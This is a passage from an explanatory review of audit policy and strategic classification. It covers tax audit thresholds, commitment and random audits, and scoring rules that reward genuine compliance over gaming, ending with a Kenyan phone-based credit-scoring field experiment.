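Auditing from the bottom up works because ruling out the lowest reports raises what every richer trader pays. Moving the threshold from $30,000 to $31,000 takes about 7 more audits and adds $200 to the bills of nearly 700 traders, which brings in about $21,000 per audit. At a threshold of $80,000, the same $1,000 increase would affect only about 200 traders and bring in about $6,000 per audit.

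The rule is hard on the poor, since all 200 audits in the example fall on honest traders with low incomes, while a trader who earns $100,000 pays tax on $30,000. *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article from Caltech, describes work by the economists Kim Border and Joel Sobel on an ideal system that would give rebates to some of the people found honest in an audit. Border did not expect rebates to become law, because legislators would be reluctant to reward people for doing what they ought to do anyway.

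With more data, a tax office can set different thresholds for different kinds of business. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) describes how Italy gave each small firm its own published threshold, based on its predicted revenue. But if taxpayers supply the data, they can falsify that too. Suppose the threshold is $30,000 for repair work and $50,000 for installation work. An installer who earns $80,000 could claim to do repairs and report $30,000.

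Hämäläinen and colleagues show that the office must then check every report below the higher threshold, either by auditing income in full or by making a cheaper check that the trader does repairs. Even the cheaper checks may use a lot of resources, because every genuine repairer who earns more than $30,000 will also report $30,000 and need one. Setting thresholds based on unchecked data can be worse than ignoring the data. In this model, reported incomes can bunch under the best policy, but false claims about the type of work indicate that the office is checking too little.

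### When deterrence works, audits find nothing

A threshold rule requires commitment, meaning the office announces its policy before people file and then carries it out whatever they report. Once the returns are in, officials in the example know that reports below $30,000 are true and almost all reports of exactly $30,000 are false. They could collect more this year by auditing the second group instead. But if traders expect this, nothing stops them from reporting less than $30,000. Graetz and colleagues call announced audits that an agency would rather not carry out "empty threats".

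Common performance measures add to the temptation. In the table, random audits have a perfect hit rate and a much higher audit yield than the threshold rule, but they collect $2.1 million less in total. The IRS's no-change rate would be 100% under the threshold rule. Alm, Jackson and McKee cite a 1990 study by Dubin, Graetz and Wilde, who estimated from US state-level data for 1977 to 1986 that each $1 collected directly through audits came with another $6 of revenue. The effect of audits is difficult to separate from other differences between states in data like these, but even a quarter of the estimated effect would be larger than the direct yield.

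The same problem arises inside an agency. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, point out that auditors rewarded for the evasion they find will neglect the low reports and audit the firms at the threshold, while auditors with no reward may not do the work. Di Porto and colleagues examined audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes, and could not reject the hypothesis that its auditors were trying to catch as many cheaters as possible. They estimated that a committed threshold rule would raise revenue by only about 5%, partly because INPS already seemed to be collecting more than 80% of the achievable maximum. Both figures depend heavily on their model, because they had no random audits and had to infer how much evasion the auditors missed.

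A score that predicts audit yield therefore leaves out much of what an audit achieves. Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions*, work out how an agency should combine the predicted yield with the change in other people's reporting, the agency's costs and the costs to the person audited. They also value new information, such as extra reports from banks, by how much it explains of the variation between people in the overall benefit of an audit. Information can thus improve predictions of yield without improving the choice of audits by much.

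### What happens without commitment

Graetz and colleagues model an agency that cannot commit to an audit policy in advance and audits whenever it expects an audit to bring in more than it costs. Taxpayers have either a high or a low income. Some always report honestly, and the rest, called strategic, evade if it pays.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 traders have low incomes and owe nothing, while 400 have high incomes and owe $10,000 each. Of those 400, 300 are strategic. The fine is $5,000 and an audit costs the tax office $3,000. An audit that catches an evader brings in $15,000 in tax and fine, so auditing low reports breaks even when 3,000/15,000, or 20%, of them are false. If more than 20% were false, the office would audit every low report, and no strategic trader would lie. If fewer were false, it would audit none, and every strategic trader would lie. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium,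 20% of low reports are false and the office audits two thirds of all low reports, which leaves strategic traders indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

150 traders evade by reporting low incomes, alongside the 600 who really have them. The office carries out 500 audits and catches 100 evaders, and the $1.5 million it recovers just covers the cost of the audits. If the office could commit in advance to auditing two thirds of low reports (or slightly more, to break the tie between evading and reporting honestly), everyone would report honestly and it would need only 400 audits. Its hit rate would be zero because there would be no evaders to catch, but it would collect $2.8 million after audit costs instead of $2.5 million.

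In this equilibrium, the hit rate is a poor measure of how good the score is, because it equals the cost of an audit divided by what a successful audit recovers. If the cost of an audit rose to $3,750, the number of evaders would rise from 150 to 200, and the hit rate would rise to 25%. Suppose instead that a new score uses records nobody can fake to clear 300 of the low-income traders. The evaders then have half as many honest people to hide among, so their number falls to 75 and the number of audits to 250. The hit rate is still 20%, even though the new score has halved evasion.

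A more doubtful prediction of the model is that adding strategic taxpayers has no effect on total evasion. If all 400 high-income traders were strategic, there would still be 150 evaders, because the office would audit everyone if there were any more. Graetz and colleagues warn against basing policy on this result. It can fail, for example, when the office has a limited budget.

With a fixed audit budget, whether people do better by being honest can also depend on how many others are honest. Suppose the office always spends 450 audits on low reports. If everyone is honest, there are 600 such reports and the audit chance is 75%, so strategic traders do better by being honest. If all 300 strategic traders lie, there are 900 low reports and the chance falls to 50%, so they do better by lying. Either outcome can therefore persist. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang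 (2026) look for audit policies that work well even in the equilibrium that is worst for the regulator. They give fast methods for finding policies with very close to the best possible guarantee, with or without a fixed budget. When audits are costly but unlimited in number, they show that, under certain assumptions, audit rates fixed in advance do as well as rates that respond to the pattern of reports.

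### Why some audits should be random

Drawing lots among suspects is essential to deterrence, as the example with 60 suspects showed. A light random check on everybody else deters much less. An audit chance of 1% deters only people whose loss if caught would be at least 100 times their gain, perhaps because they would lose a professional licence. *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, a summary of an article in the journal *Public Choice*, also argues that random audits are fair, because everyone subject to them has a similar chance of selection.

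Random audits are more valuable as a remedy for selective labels. The office needs a fair number of them to find out whether any of the 940 taxpayers not on its list of suspects have learned to look safe. If 2% of the 940 are evading, 50 random audits will miss every evader more than a third of the time, and 150 will do so about 4% of the time. In the 1980s, the random programme behind the DIF formula carried out 50,000 line-by-line audits every two or three years, according to Caltech. Graetz and colleagues add that auditors could still miss hidden cash income and that the programme generally missed people who filed no return, so the results showed only the evasion that a careful auditor could detect.

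When the threat of an audit deters the people whom a model flags as likely evaders, audits of them find nothing. If the regulator retrains the model on those results, the model will treat these people's features as signs of honesty and direct audits elsewhere. They can then start evading. Auditing the flagged people at random would produce the same misleading data, because they comply only under threat. To avoid this, the regulator needs to record the audit risk each person faced and estimate how that person would behave without it.

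### Adding audits to strategic classification

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an office that grants a benefit to everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Some features come from official records and the rest from the applicants. An applicant who lies is penalized only if an audit exposes the lie, and then loses the benefit and pays a fine. Without audits, the office can prevent lying only by ignoring everything applicants say about themselves.

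With audits, it can use that information. Estornell and colleagues call a passing application suspicious if the records leave open the possibility that the true score is below the threshold. They prove that the best policy is to audit all suspicious applications with the same probability and skip those that the records already confirm. Every successful lie is worth the same, so liars would choose whichever false story had the lowest audit chance, and an uneven policy would leave them a weak spot. If the fine is *c* times the value of the benefit, telling the truth is the best choice when

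(1 + *c*) × audit chance ≥ 1.

If the fine is half the benefit, the required audit chance is again two thirds. If 100 applicants pass and the records confirm 40 of them, the office must audit 40 of the remaining 60. The result holds if other applicants are honest, audits are error-free and the office knows how features are distributed in the population.

The problem is harder when the number of places is fixed, because when a liar is caught, the place goes to somebody else. Giving every successful applicant the same chance of an audit may then be worse than the best policy, but Estornell and colleagues put an upper bound on the difference. With 60 places, 30 audits and the same fine, the most anyone can gain by lying exceeds the figure under the best policy by no more than a quarter of the benefit's value.

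*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a regulator who chooses the classifier and the audits together. In its example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2, and being caught lying costs a further 2. If the chance of an audit is 5%, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If the chance is 40%, lying costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The asset figure is as easy to fake as before, but the lender can now rely on it. Without audits, the lender would have to give it less weight or drop it, as in the models of Frankel and Kartik and of Björkegren and colleagues.

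Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best policy often leaves some gaming in place, because deterring the last few people isn't worth it. If audits sometimes lead to false accusations, auditing more than deterrence requires only adds to them. Applicants respond to the probability of an audit multiplied by the loss from being caught, so a regulator can deter them equally well with rare audits and severe penalties or with frequent audits and mild ones. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties, but frequent audits with milder penalties can be better for society.

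Computing the best audit policy can be very hard. To decide whether an application is suspicious, the office may have to search through every set of answers that fits the applicant's records, and 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. Measuring how much incentive to lie remains under that policy is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a search problem instead of finding one. It is hard because each liar's chance of being audited depends on how many other people are likely to look suspicious. But both tasks become manageable for linear and logistic scores, two of the most common kinds, if the distribution of features is simple enough.

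Ebrahimi and Franceschetti identify another difficulty, which arises when people can fake in several ways. Auditing travel claims won't deter Dana, the electrician from earlier, if the same holiday costs can go under materials. The tax office has to make both kinds of false claim unattractive, and other taxpayers will have other combinations. If the total amount of checking is capped, choosing which combinations to cover is NP-hard. If the office can instead pay for as many checks as are worth their cost, an efficient method finds the policy that maximizes the value of deterring people minus the cost of the checks. An agency with a fixed number of examiners faces the capped problem, but it can still solve it exactly if only a few lines on the return are easy to fake.

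## Can a classifier reward real compliance?

Audits deter false paperwork by making it risky. A regulator can also choose features and weights so that honest work raises a score more than faking does. Fixed-label models of gaming can't show when this is possible, because true compliance never changes in them. In other models, people can either game the classifier or change their true compliance.

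### Bookkeeping, polishing and a trick

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort between several activities. Each activity raises one or more features at a known rate. The evaluator sees the features but not the activities, and publishes a rule that turns the features into a score. The person then divides their effort to get the highest score. The main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework.

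Suppose a tax office gives each return a paperwork score, for how complete the documents look, and a match score, for how well the return agrees with reports from customers and banks. Dana, the electrician, can raise these scores in three ways. For the trick in the last row, she might persuade friendly customers to file false reports that agree with her return.

| One hour of | Adds to paperwork score | Adds to match score |
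|---|---|---|
| Proper bookkeeping | 1 | 2 |
| Polishing documents | 2 | 0 |
| The matching trick | 0 | 5 |

The first comparison is between bookkeeping and polishing, without the trick. Polishing raises the paperwork score twice as fast as bookkeeping does, but bookkeeping also raises the match score. If paperwork has a weight of 1 and the match score a weight of *w*, an hour of polishing is worth 2 and an hour of bookkeeping is worth 1 + 2*w*, so bookkeeping is worth more when *w* is more than one half.

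Once the trick is available, no value of *w* makes bookkeeping the best choice. The trick is worth 5*w* an hour, so bookkeeping beats it only if *w* is below one third, but *w* must also be above one half. A more complicated rule would not help. Instead of an hour of bookkeeping, Dana can spend 33 minutes polishing and 27 minutes on the trick, which adds 1.1 to the paperwork score and 2.25 to the match score. Both gains are larger than those from bookkeeping, so any rule that rewards higher scores will favour polishing and the trick over bookkeeping. The office could instead treat very good figures as suspicious, but that would also penalise the most careful traders.

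Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into an exact test. They find the least time in which a person could use other activities to raise every feature by at least as much as an hour of the wanted activity would. Here it is 54 minutes, with 30 spent on polishing and 24 on the trick. If the least time is under an hour, no rule that rewards higher features can elicit any of the wanted activity. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the features makes it optimal to spend all the time on the wanted activity. A similar test applies to mixtures of activities. So if any rule that rewards higher features works, a weighted sum works too.

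The proof uses linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best mix under fixed limits. It treats the weights as prices for points, set so that an hour of any activity earns at most $1. By a standard duality theorem, the most an hour of bookkeeping can earn in dollars equals the length of its quickest replacement in hours. At 50 cents for a paperwork point and 20 cents for a match point, polishing and the trick each earn $1 an hour and bookkeeping earns 90 cents, which is the most it can earn under the limit. If the quickest replacement took a full hour, some prices would let bookkeeping earn $1 with no other activity earning more. Diminishing returns change which weights work, but they don't affect whether such weights exist.

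Suppose the trick added only 3 points an hour, perhaps because the office had started to audit customers' reports. It would now take 70 minutes of faking to match an hour of bookkeeping, and any *w* between one half and 1 would make bookkeeping the best choice, even though each fake would still be the fastest way to raise its own score. If the office dropped the paperwork score because it is easy to fake, the trick would add 3 points an hour and bookkeeping only 2. The advice to give easily faked features less weight can therefore fail if the regulator applies it to one feature at a time.

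Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how fast each activity raises each feature, and that these rates are the same for everyone. A second trader might be worse than Dana at polishing, gaining 1.5 points an hour, but better at the trick, gaining 4.5. This trader would keep proper books only if *w* is between 0.25 and 0.4, while Dana, with the weaker version of the trick, does so only if *w* is between 0.5 and 1. The office could get either of them to keep proper books, but no single set of weights works for both. The model also includes only the effort each activity takes, not money. Honest books would cost Dana the tax on $9,000 of family holidays as well, so a good score would have to be worth at least that much more.

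### What causes compliance

The office in this example already knows that bookkeeping leads to compliance and polishing doesn't. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, ask what it takes to know this. They call genuine change "improvement" and say that a rule incentivises it if people's responses to the rule cause a better average outcome.

Suppose past audits show that traders who use accounting software file fewer false returns. The software may prevent mistakes, or careful traders may be the ones who buy it. A score that uses this feature predicts equally well in both cases until people respond to it. If the software prevents mistakes, rewarding its use will reduce them. If it is only a sign of care, careless traders will buy it and keep filing the same returns. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*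 (2023) describes the fixed-label model as one in which no visible feature causes the outcome, even indirectly.

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that incentivise improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose an analyst knows that two variables, A and B, are directly linked, but not which one causes the other. The analyst treats B as the outcome, assumes that people can change only A, and looks for a rule that gives them an incentive to improve B. If such a rule exists, A causes B; otherwise, B causes A. Repeating this for each linked pair gives the direction of every link. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, which holds in many standard models but not all.

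Past data alone are generally not enough to determine these directions, or therefore to design such a rule. The researchers stress that their theorems "are not hardness results per se", since experiments or outside knowledge can supply what the data lack. For example, a tax office could give accounting software to a random group of traders, then audit both them and a group without it.

A score can reward real compliance even if it uses features that don't cause compliance. In the example above, the match score rewarded bookkeeping, although a good match with third-party reports is a consequence of an honest return. Miller and colleagues give a case in which a cause X raises an outcome Y, which in turn raises a feature Z, and the score uses only Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people also improve X, which raises Y. With one cost function that fits their formula,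 Y rises by half a unit. If the interaction term in that function has the opposite sign, Y falls by half a unit under the same score. Podimata's distinction between causal and proxy features therefore isn't enough to predict the response without knowing how hard each change is to make.

### Accuracy against improvement

Even a regulator that knows the causes may have to choose between sorting people correctly and getting more of them to comply. The earlier traders, for example, are spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, are compliant from 60 upwards, and will each move up by as much as 20 points to get clearance. If all this movement is faking, the most accurate cut-off is 80, as before. If it is all genuine, a cut-off of 60 also produces no errors, and it leads everyone between 40 and 60 to become compliant, which raises the share of compliant traders from 40% to 60%. A cut-off of 80 would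 not raise that share, because only traders who already comply would respond to it.

Now suppose that at every level half the traders can only fake and half can only improve. At a cut-off of 60, 10% of all traders fake their way to clearance and another 10% become compliant. At 70, both figures are 5%, and at 80 both are zero. For each wrong clearance the office prevents by raising the cut-off, one fewer trader becomes compliant. The most accurate cut-off is still 80, although it is the worst in this range for compliance.

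In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) go to the other extreme and look for the rule that raises average true quality the most, regardless of how accurately it classifies people. In their model, every change in a feature is real, and the evaluator knows how each feature affects quality but can see only some of the features. If people benefit from each extra point of their score, the best weighted sum weights each visible feature in proportion to its true effect. The evaluator doesn't need to know how common different combinations of features are.

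A pass mark makes the distribution of people's starting points important, because people respond only if reaching the mark is worth the effort. Adapting the researchers' example, suppose compliance depends equally on three habits, and the office can see two of them, numbering invoices and reconciling accounts. No trader numbers invoices yet, reconciliation varies over a range of 20 units, and traders will move at most 1 unit to pass. If the office requires 1 unit of invoice numbering, everyone does it. If it sets a mark on the properly weighted sum of both habits, only traders near the mark respond, and the total improvement is at most one twentieth as large. But the invoice rule is useless for deciding whom to check, because everyone fails it before responding and passes it afterwards.

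Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, let the designer choose a point between these extremes. They divide features into improvable ones, which change the true outcome, manipulable ones, which don't, and immutable ones, such as age. Their method then picks the classifier that minimises

manipulation risk + λ × improvement risk.

Manipulation risk is the classifier's error rate if people change only manipulable features. Improvement risk is the share of people who would still fail after changing only improvable features. The method weights improvement risk by λ. If λ is zero, it focuses on resisting manipulation, and if λ is very large, it passes everyone.

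Chen and colleagues also prove that if any manipulable feature has a nonzero weight, almost everyone who responds will change it to some extent, because under their cost formula it costs least to spread a change over several features. If the costs of changing different features don't interact, and a unit of genuine change costs twice as much as a unit of manipulation, the improvable feature needs four times the weight just to make people change both by the same amount. Passing also costs more for people who find manipulation harder than for people with the same features who can manipulate easily.

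In tests on simulated and real datasets, their classifiers were about as accurate as existing ones and led to more improvement and less manipulation, even when some features were in the wrong category. However, the researchers calculated people's responses from their model rather than observing them. The method depends on knowing which features are improvable, and they treat any doubtful feature as manipulable. They also assume that changing a feature of one kind never makes a feature of the other kind easier to change, which excludes the interaction that Miller and colleagues' score relied on.

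### When complying gets people further than faking

Anyone who can fake the same increase for less money has no reason to improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes instead that genuine improvement costs more than faking but tends to raise the score further. The size of the increase is random in the model, but an example with fixed amounts shows how it works. Suppose traders can either fake 5 points for $200 or improve by 20 points for $600, and clearance is worth $1,000.

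At a cut-off of 60, traders between 55 and 60 fake, those between 40 and 55 improve, and those below 40 do nothing. The office wrongly clears 5% of all traders. If it raises the cut-off to 65, traders between 45 and 60 have to improve because faking 5 points is no longer enough. Only traders between 60 and 65 fake, and they already comply. The share of traders who become compliant stays at 15%, and the office wrongly clears nobody. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find the same pattern in their model. A firm that anticipates gaming sets a stricter threshold for its own benefit, which also pushes unqualified people towards improving.

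Alhanouti and Naghizadeh then add a fairness rule that requires two groups to have equal acceptance rates, either overall or among qualified people. A firm that ignores people's responses can satisfy this rule in a way that weakens the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. If the office in the example lowers one group's cut-off from 65 to 55, traders between 55 and 60 pass without doing anything, and the share of the group that becomes compliant falls from 15% to 10%. According to the paper, a firm that anticipates responses can meet the same rule and preserve the incentive. This requires a separate threshold for each group, which a regulator may not be allowed to use. The result also assumes that faking can raise a score by less than improvement can, but a good accountant may be able to fake 20 points as easily as 5.

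### Repeated reviews

Genuine change can also pay because it lasts. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study people who face a review in every period and move up a level, stay where they are or move down. Higher levels bring larger rewards. Let *c*⁺ be the cost of a genuine point and *c*⁻ the cost of a faked one. A fraction γ of each genuine gain survives to the next period, and people value a dollar in the next period at β dollars now. Huang and colleagues prove that nobody will ever choose to improve if

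(1 − βγ)*c*⁺ > *c*⁻.

Suppose a genuine point costs $100 and a faked one $50. If there were only one review, people would fake the point. But if 80% of a genuine point lasts until next year, it saves $80 of work then, which is worth $72 now if β is 0.9. The real cost of the genuine point is therefore $28, while people have to buy a faked point again every year. If only half of the gain lasted, the real cost would be $55, more than the $50 for faking, and no choice of thresholds could make improvement worthwhile.

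Even when improvement is possible, the office has to set the thresholds well. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level can itself make people better qualified, as when a promoted student gets more attention from teachers. If a threshold is too low, people improve only part of the way, if at all, and fake the rest, because they expect the higher level to make them better qualified. If it is too high, keeping up the required standard isn't worth the effort, so people fake if they can reach the threshold that way and otherwise give up. If it is in between, people who start close enough improve. Huang and colleagues show that under fairly mild conditions, a series of well-spaced levels can bring people to any desired standard through honest effort alone.

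Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, reach a similar result for reviews with uncertain outcomes. They find that small steps between levels can give people who never game higher long-run rewards than people who never improve. If the levels are badly chosen, completely unqualified people can reach very high levels by gaming.

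A tax office could copy this structure by checking traders less often as their record improves. The assumptions about patience and lasting gains fit some kinds of compliance better than others. A trader who sets up a good bookkeeping system will find next year's accounts easier, but declaring income honestly brings no similar lasting gain, because paying the full tax this year doesn't reduce the tax on next year's income. Under the model, the scheme would also have little influence on traders who expect to close their business soon.

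### Learning a rule when people can improve

So far the regulator has known where the line between compliance and violation lies. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that has to learn it from past cases. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual standard in learning theory, which requires that the learned rule very probably has a small error, given enough cases. In this model everyone can reach a certain set of positions, and people who would fail move to one that passes if they can. Their true status then changes to match the new position.

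Suppose past audits found violations among traders with up to 58 points and none among those with 62 or more. The true line is somewhere between the two, but the office doesn't know where. If it sets the cut-off at 62, every trader who can reach 62 does so and really is compliant. The office then makes no errors, whereas in ordinary learning it would have to accept some in the gap. Caution works because people whom the rule wrongly rejects can correct the mistake by improving, while people whom it wrongly accepts have no reason to improve. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) extends the argument to past cases with some wrong labels and to cases that arrive one at a time.

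The guarantee leaves out the extra work of a trader at 61 who was already compliant, which Milli and colleagues would count as social burden. More importantly, it fails if the movement is fake. If everyone can fake 20 points, a cut-off of 62 wrongly clears the 18% of traders between 42 and 60.

In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Naggita (2026) studies people who can either comply or fake compliance. In simulations based on three public datasets and one artificial one, more cautious classifiers made fewer errors, but too much caution could reduce the number of correct acceptances minus the number of wrong ones. Naggita also considers an evaluator that chooses which criteria to accept, knowing that people will meet whichever one is easiest for them. For a tax office, the criteria might be an accountant's certificate or a year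 of digital records. Accepting an additional criterion can do harm if it is easy to fake, because it attracts people who would otherwise have met a genuine one. Naggita's algorithm finds the criteria that let through the most qualified people and no unqualified ones. If the evaluator tolerates a limited number of unqualified people, the problem is NP-hard.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) models the amount of improvement as dependent on the published rule. If 70% of past traders with monthly accounts filed correctly, against 40% of those without, the model assumes that a trader who starts keeping monthly accounts to pass becomes 70% likely to file correctly, up from 40%. Under this assumption, the regulator doesn't need to sort features into causes and proxies. With a single feature, the most accurate threshold is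 at least as high as the one that ignores responses and no higher than the one that treats every response as gaming.

All of this assumes that the old relationship between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. The Lucas critique is a warning against this assumption, and Miller and colleagues would ask whether keeping monthly accounts causes traders to file correct returns. A tax office can test the assumption by auditing a random sample of the traders who changed their features after it published the rule.

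### Four design choices and their problems

Verified features, such as reports from employers and banks, make it harder to score well without honest work. In the bookkeeping example, the match score is useful because polishing cannot raise it. But such records cover only part of what people do, and a score that relies on them gives people a reason to stay out of them, as Dana could by taking more cash jobs. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who studies automated decisions in welfare, on child-protection scores that count a family's past use of public services. She argues that families may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear that a score will label them high risk. Scores based on accurate records can therefore still lead people to respond in harmful ways.

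A regulator can also set weights according to how hard each feature is to fake. One refinement, based on the effort model, is to compare honest work with the combination of fakes that takes the least effort, and give weight to features that honest work raises together. The main difficulty is that the regulator has to know what everyone can do and how fast. As with the two traders with different skills, the same weights can lead one person to keep proper books and another to use tricks. These rates also change as advisers learn the rule, so weights that used to work may stop working even if the law stays the same.

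Targets within reach can motivate people whom a distant standard would discourage, but adding an easier target can also lead some people to improve less. Naggita assumes that people aim for the nearest target above them, so a trader at 40 who would have worked to reach 60 will stop at 45 if the tax office adds a target there. A set of targets that works well for one group can also work badly for another. In some cases with two groups, no shared set of targets gives both more than half of the improvement they could have had with their own targets. If a tax office publishes a target short of full compliance, traders may also see it as permission to break the rest of the law. The office could still demand all the tax due and reward progress with less frequent checks, but traders would then have less to gain from aiming at the target.

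Finally, the office can tell people how to pass. Honest traders can't respond to a rule they don't understand, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou and colleagues, 2025) models this by letting people misjudge both the classifier and what affects its features. The same advice can also help people who want to game the score, but how much it helps them depends on the wording. "Keep travel claims below $5,000" tells Dana exactly how to avoid attention, while "record the purpose of each trip on the day" describes work that makes a false claim harder to sustain. In Naggita's computer experiments, advice to take real-world actions led to more improvement than advice about individual features, but the simulated people carried out the actions honestly.

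Regulators also need to choose examples carefully. Naggita describes a tax booklet that labels some filing strategies as compliant or non-compliant for people who can't tell which are which. If the booklet contains only good examples, the tax office can achieve at least 63% of the best possible result by repeatedly adding the most helpful one. If it may also include bad examples, this method can do arbitrarily badly. The model assumes that readers avoid any strategy labelled non-compliant, but a reader who wants to evade tax might use the list for ideas.

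## Controlled experiments: people facing rules they can game

The models so far rely on assumptions about how hard it is for people to fake each feature, and most also assume that people respond in whatever way serves them best. Controlled experiments can test both.

### Measuring what it costs to fake

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through smartphone apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of their 2020 paper, reports a field experiment in Nairobi that imitated these apps. It cites a Bloomberg report about a scammer who spent months working out a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

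The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid participants through weekly "challenges" instead. In some weeks the payment was the same whatever people did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6pm (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix, August 2026). The researchers chose the behaviour and the size of the reward at random. A few challenges deducted money for each call or text.

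How much people change a behaviour for a given reward shows how costly the change is to them. In the theory's formula, the change equals the reward divided by the cost. If people send 29 more texts than usual when each one earns a cent, the cost in the formula is 1/29, or about 0.035. The 29th extra text must then cost them about a cent in money and trouble. The last column of the table applies the formula to the researchers' estimates.

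| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Seconds of average call length | 3.1 million | almost none |

Texts were much easier to fake than calls, and simple counts were easier than averages or measures of variation. Easily faked features were no less informative at the start. The phone's average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors of income or intelligence and among the easier features to change.

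People also differed in how well they could game the rules. Gaming was twice as easy for a participant at the 90th percentile of ability as for one at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so a lender could not have identified the best gamers by asking about their skills.

Many of the individual estimates are rough. In the raw data, a reward of 1 cent raised the number of texts sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people responded to the rewards overall is much stronger, as the probability of chance alone producing such a pattern is below 0.1%. Some rewards also affected other behaviours. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were estimated too imprecisely to use, so the researchers assumed that faking one feature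 does not make another easier or harder to fake.

### Fitting a rule that expects gaming

In the last stage, the app guessed a fixed characteristic of each participant, such as income, and paid more the higher its guess. A participant might see an offer of up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were a high earner. The researchers wanted each payment to match the person's true characteristic. For income, the correct payment rose with earnings and reached $10 for the top tenth.

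The researchers compared two ways of choosing the weights. The standard method was LASSO, a common form of regression that penalises large weights and drops features that add little. It finds the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. The robust method starts from the same data, but for each possible set of weights it uses the estimated costs of changing behaviour to calculate how everyone would respond, then works out how far the resulting payments would be from the correct ones. Because the researchers didn't know who was good at gaming, the method repeats this calculation with different random draws of gaming ability and chooses the weights with the smallest average squared error. Both methods could use at most three features, so that the rule would fit on a small screen.

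The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. According to the cost estimates, someone who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents for each call but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, so that person would send only about 3 fewer texts a week. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to fake.

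### What happened when participants saw the rule

The researchers kept the rule secret from some participants and showed others the formula, along with a calculator for trying out different amounts of calling and texting. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error), averaged over eight characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
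|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Published rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Published rule, as predicted by the model | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. A lender that published the robust rule instead would have an error of $4.13, which is 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule and 11% lower than that of the published standard rule. Chance would produce a gap this large between the two published rules only about 2% of the time. Publishing the robust rule raised its own error by about 11%. On normal behaviour, the robust rule was slightly worse than the standard one.

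The size of these effects is uncertain. For income alone, the difference between the two published rules could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked characteristics for which the two methods gave noticeably different rules, so the average gain may be larger than for a typical prediction task. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence to begin with, so for these two characteristics, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as either rule.

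One check casts doubt on whether disclosure makes rules less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis without participants who had earlier been rewarded for the same behaviours that the final rule used. The robust rule still beat the standard one by 12% when both were public, but disclosure no longer increased error. With disclosure, the standard rule's error fell from $5.12 to $4.68 and the robust rule's fell from $4.41 to $4.11. The errors for secret rules are very imprecise in this smaller sample, so this doesn't show that publishing a rule improves it. Still, the check means that the robust rule's advantage is better established than the 23% and 9.3% figures.

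The experiment also lost one week of data to a server failure, and the researchers later found mistakes in their estimates of the costs and of the spread of gaming ability. These mistakes probably mattered little, because the typical rule used in the experiment should have achieved 90% of the improvement available from the corrected rule.

### Simpler ways to protect a rule

Few agencies could run 19 weeks of randomised rewards before launching a score. Björkegren and colleagues used their cost estimates to simulate cheaper options.

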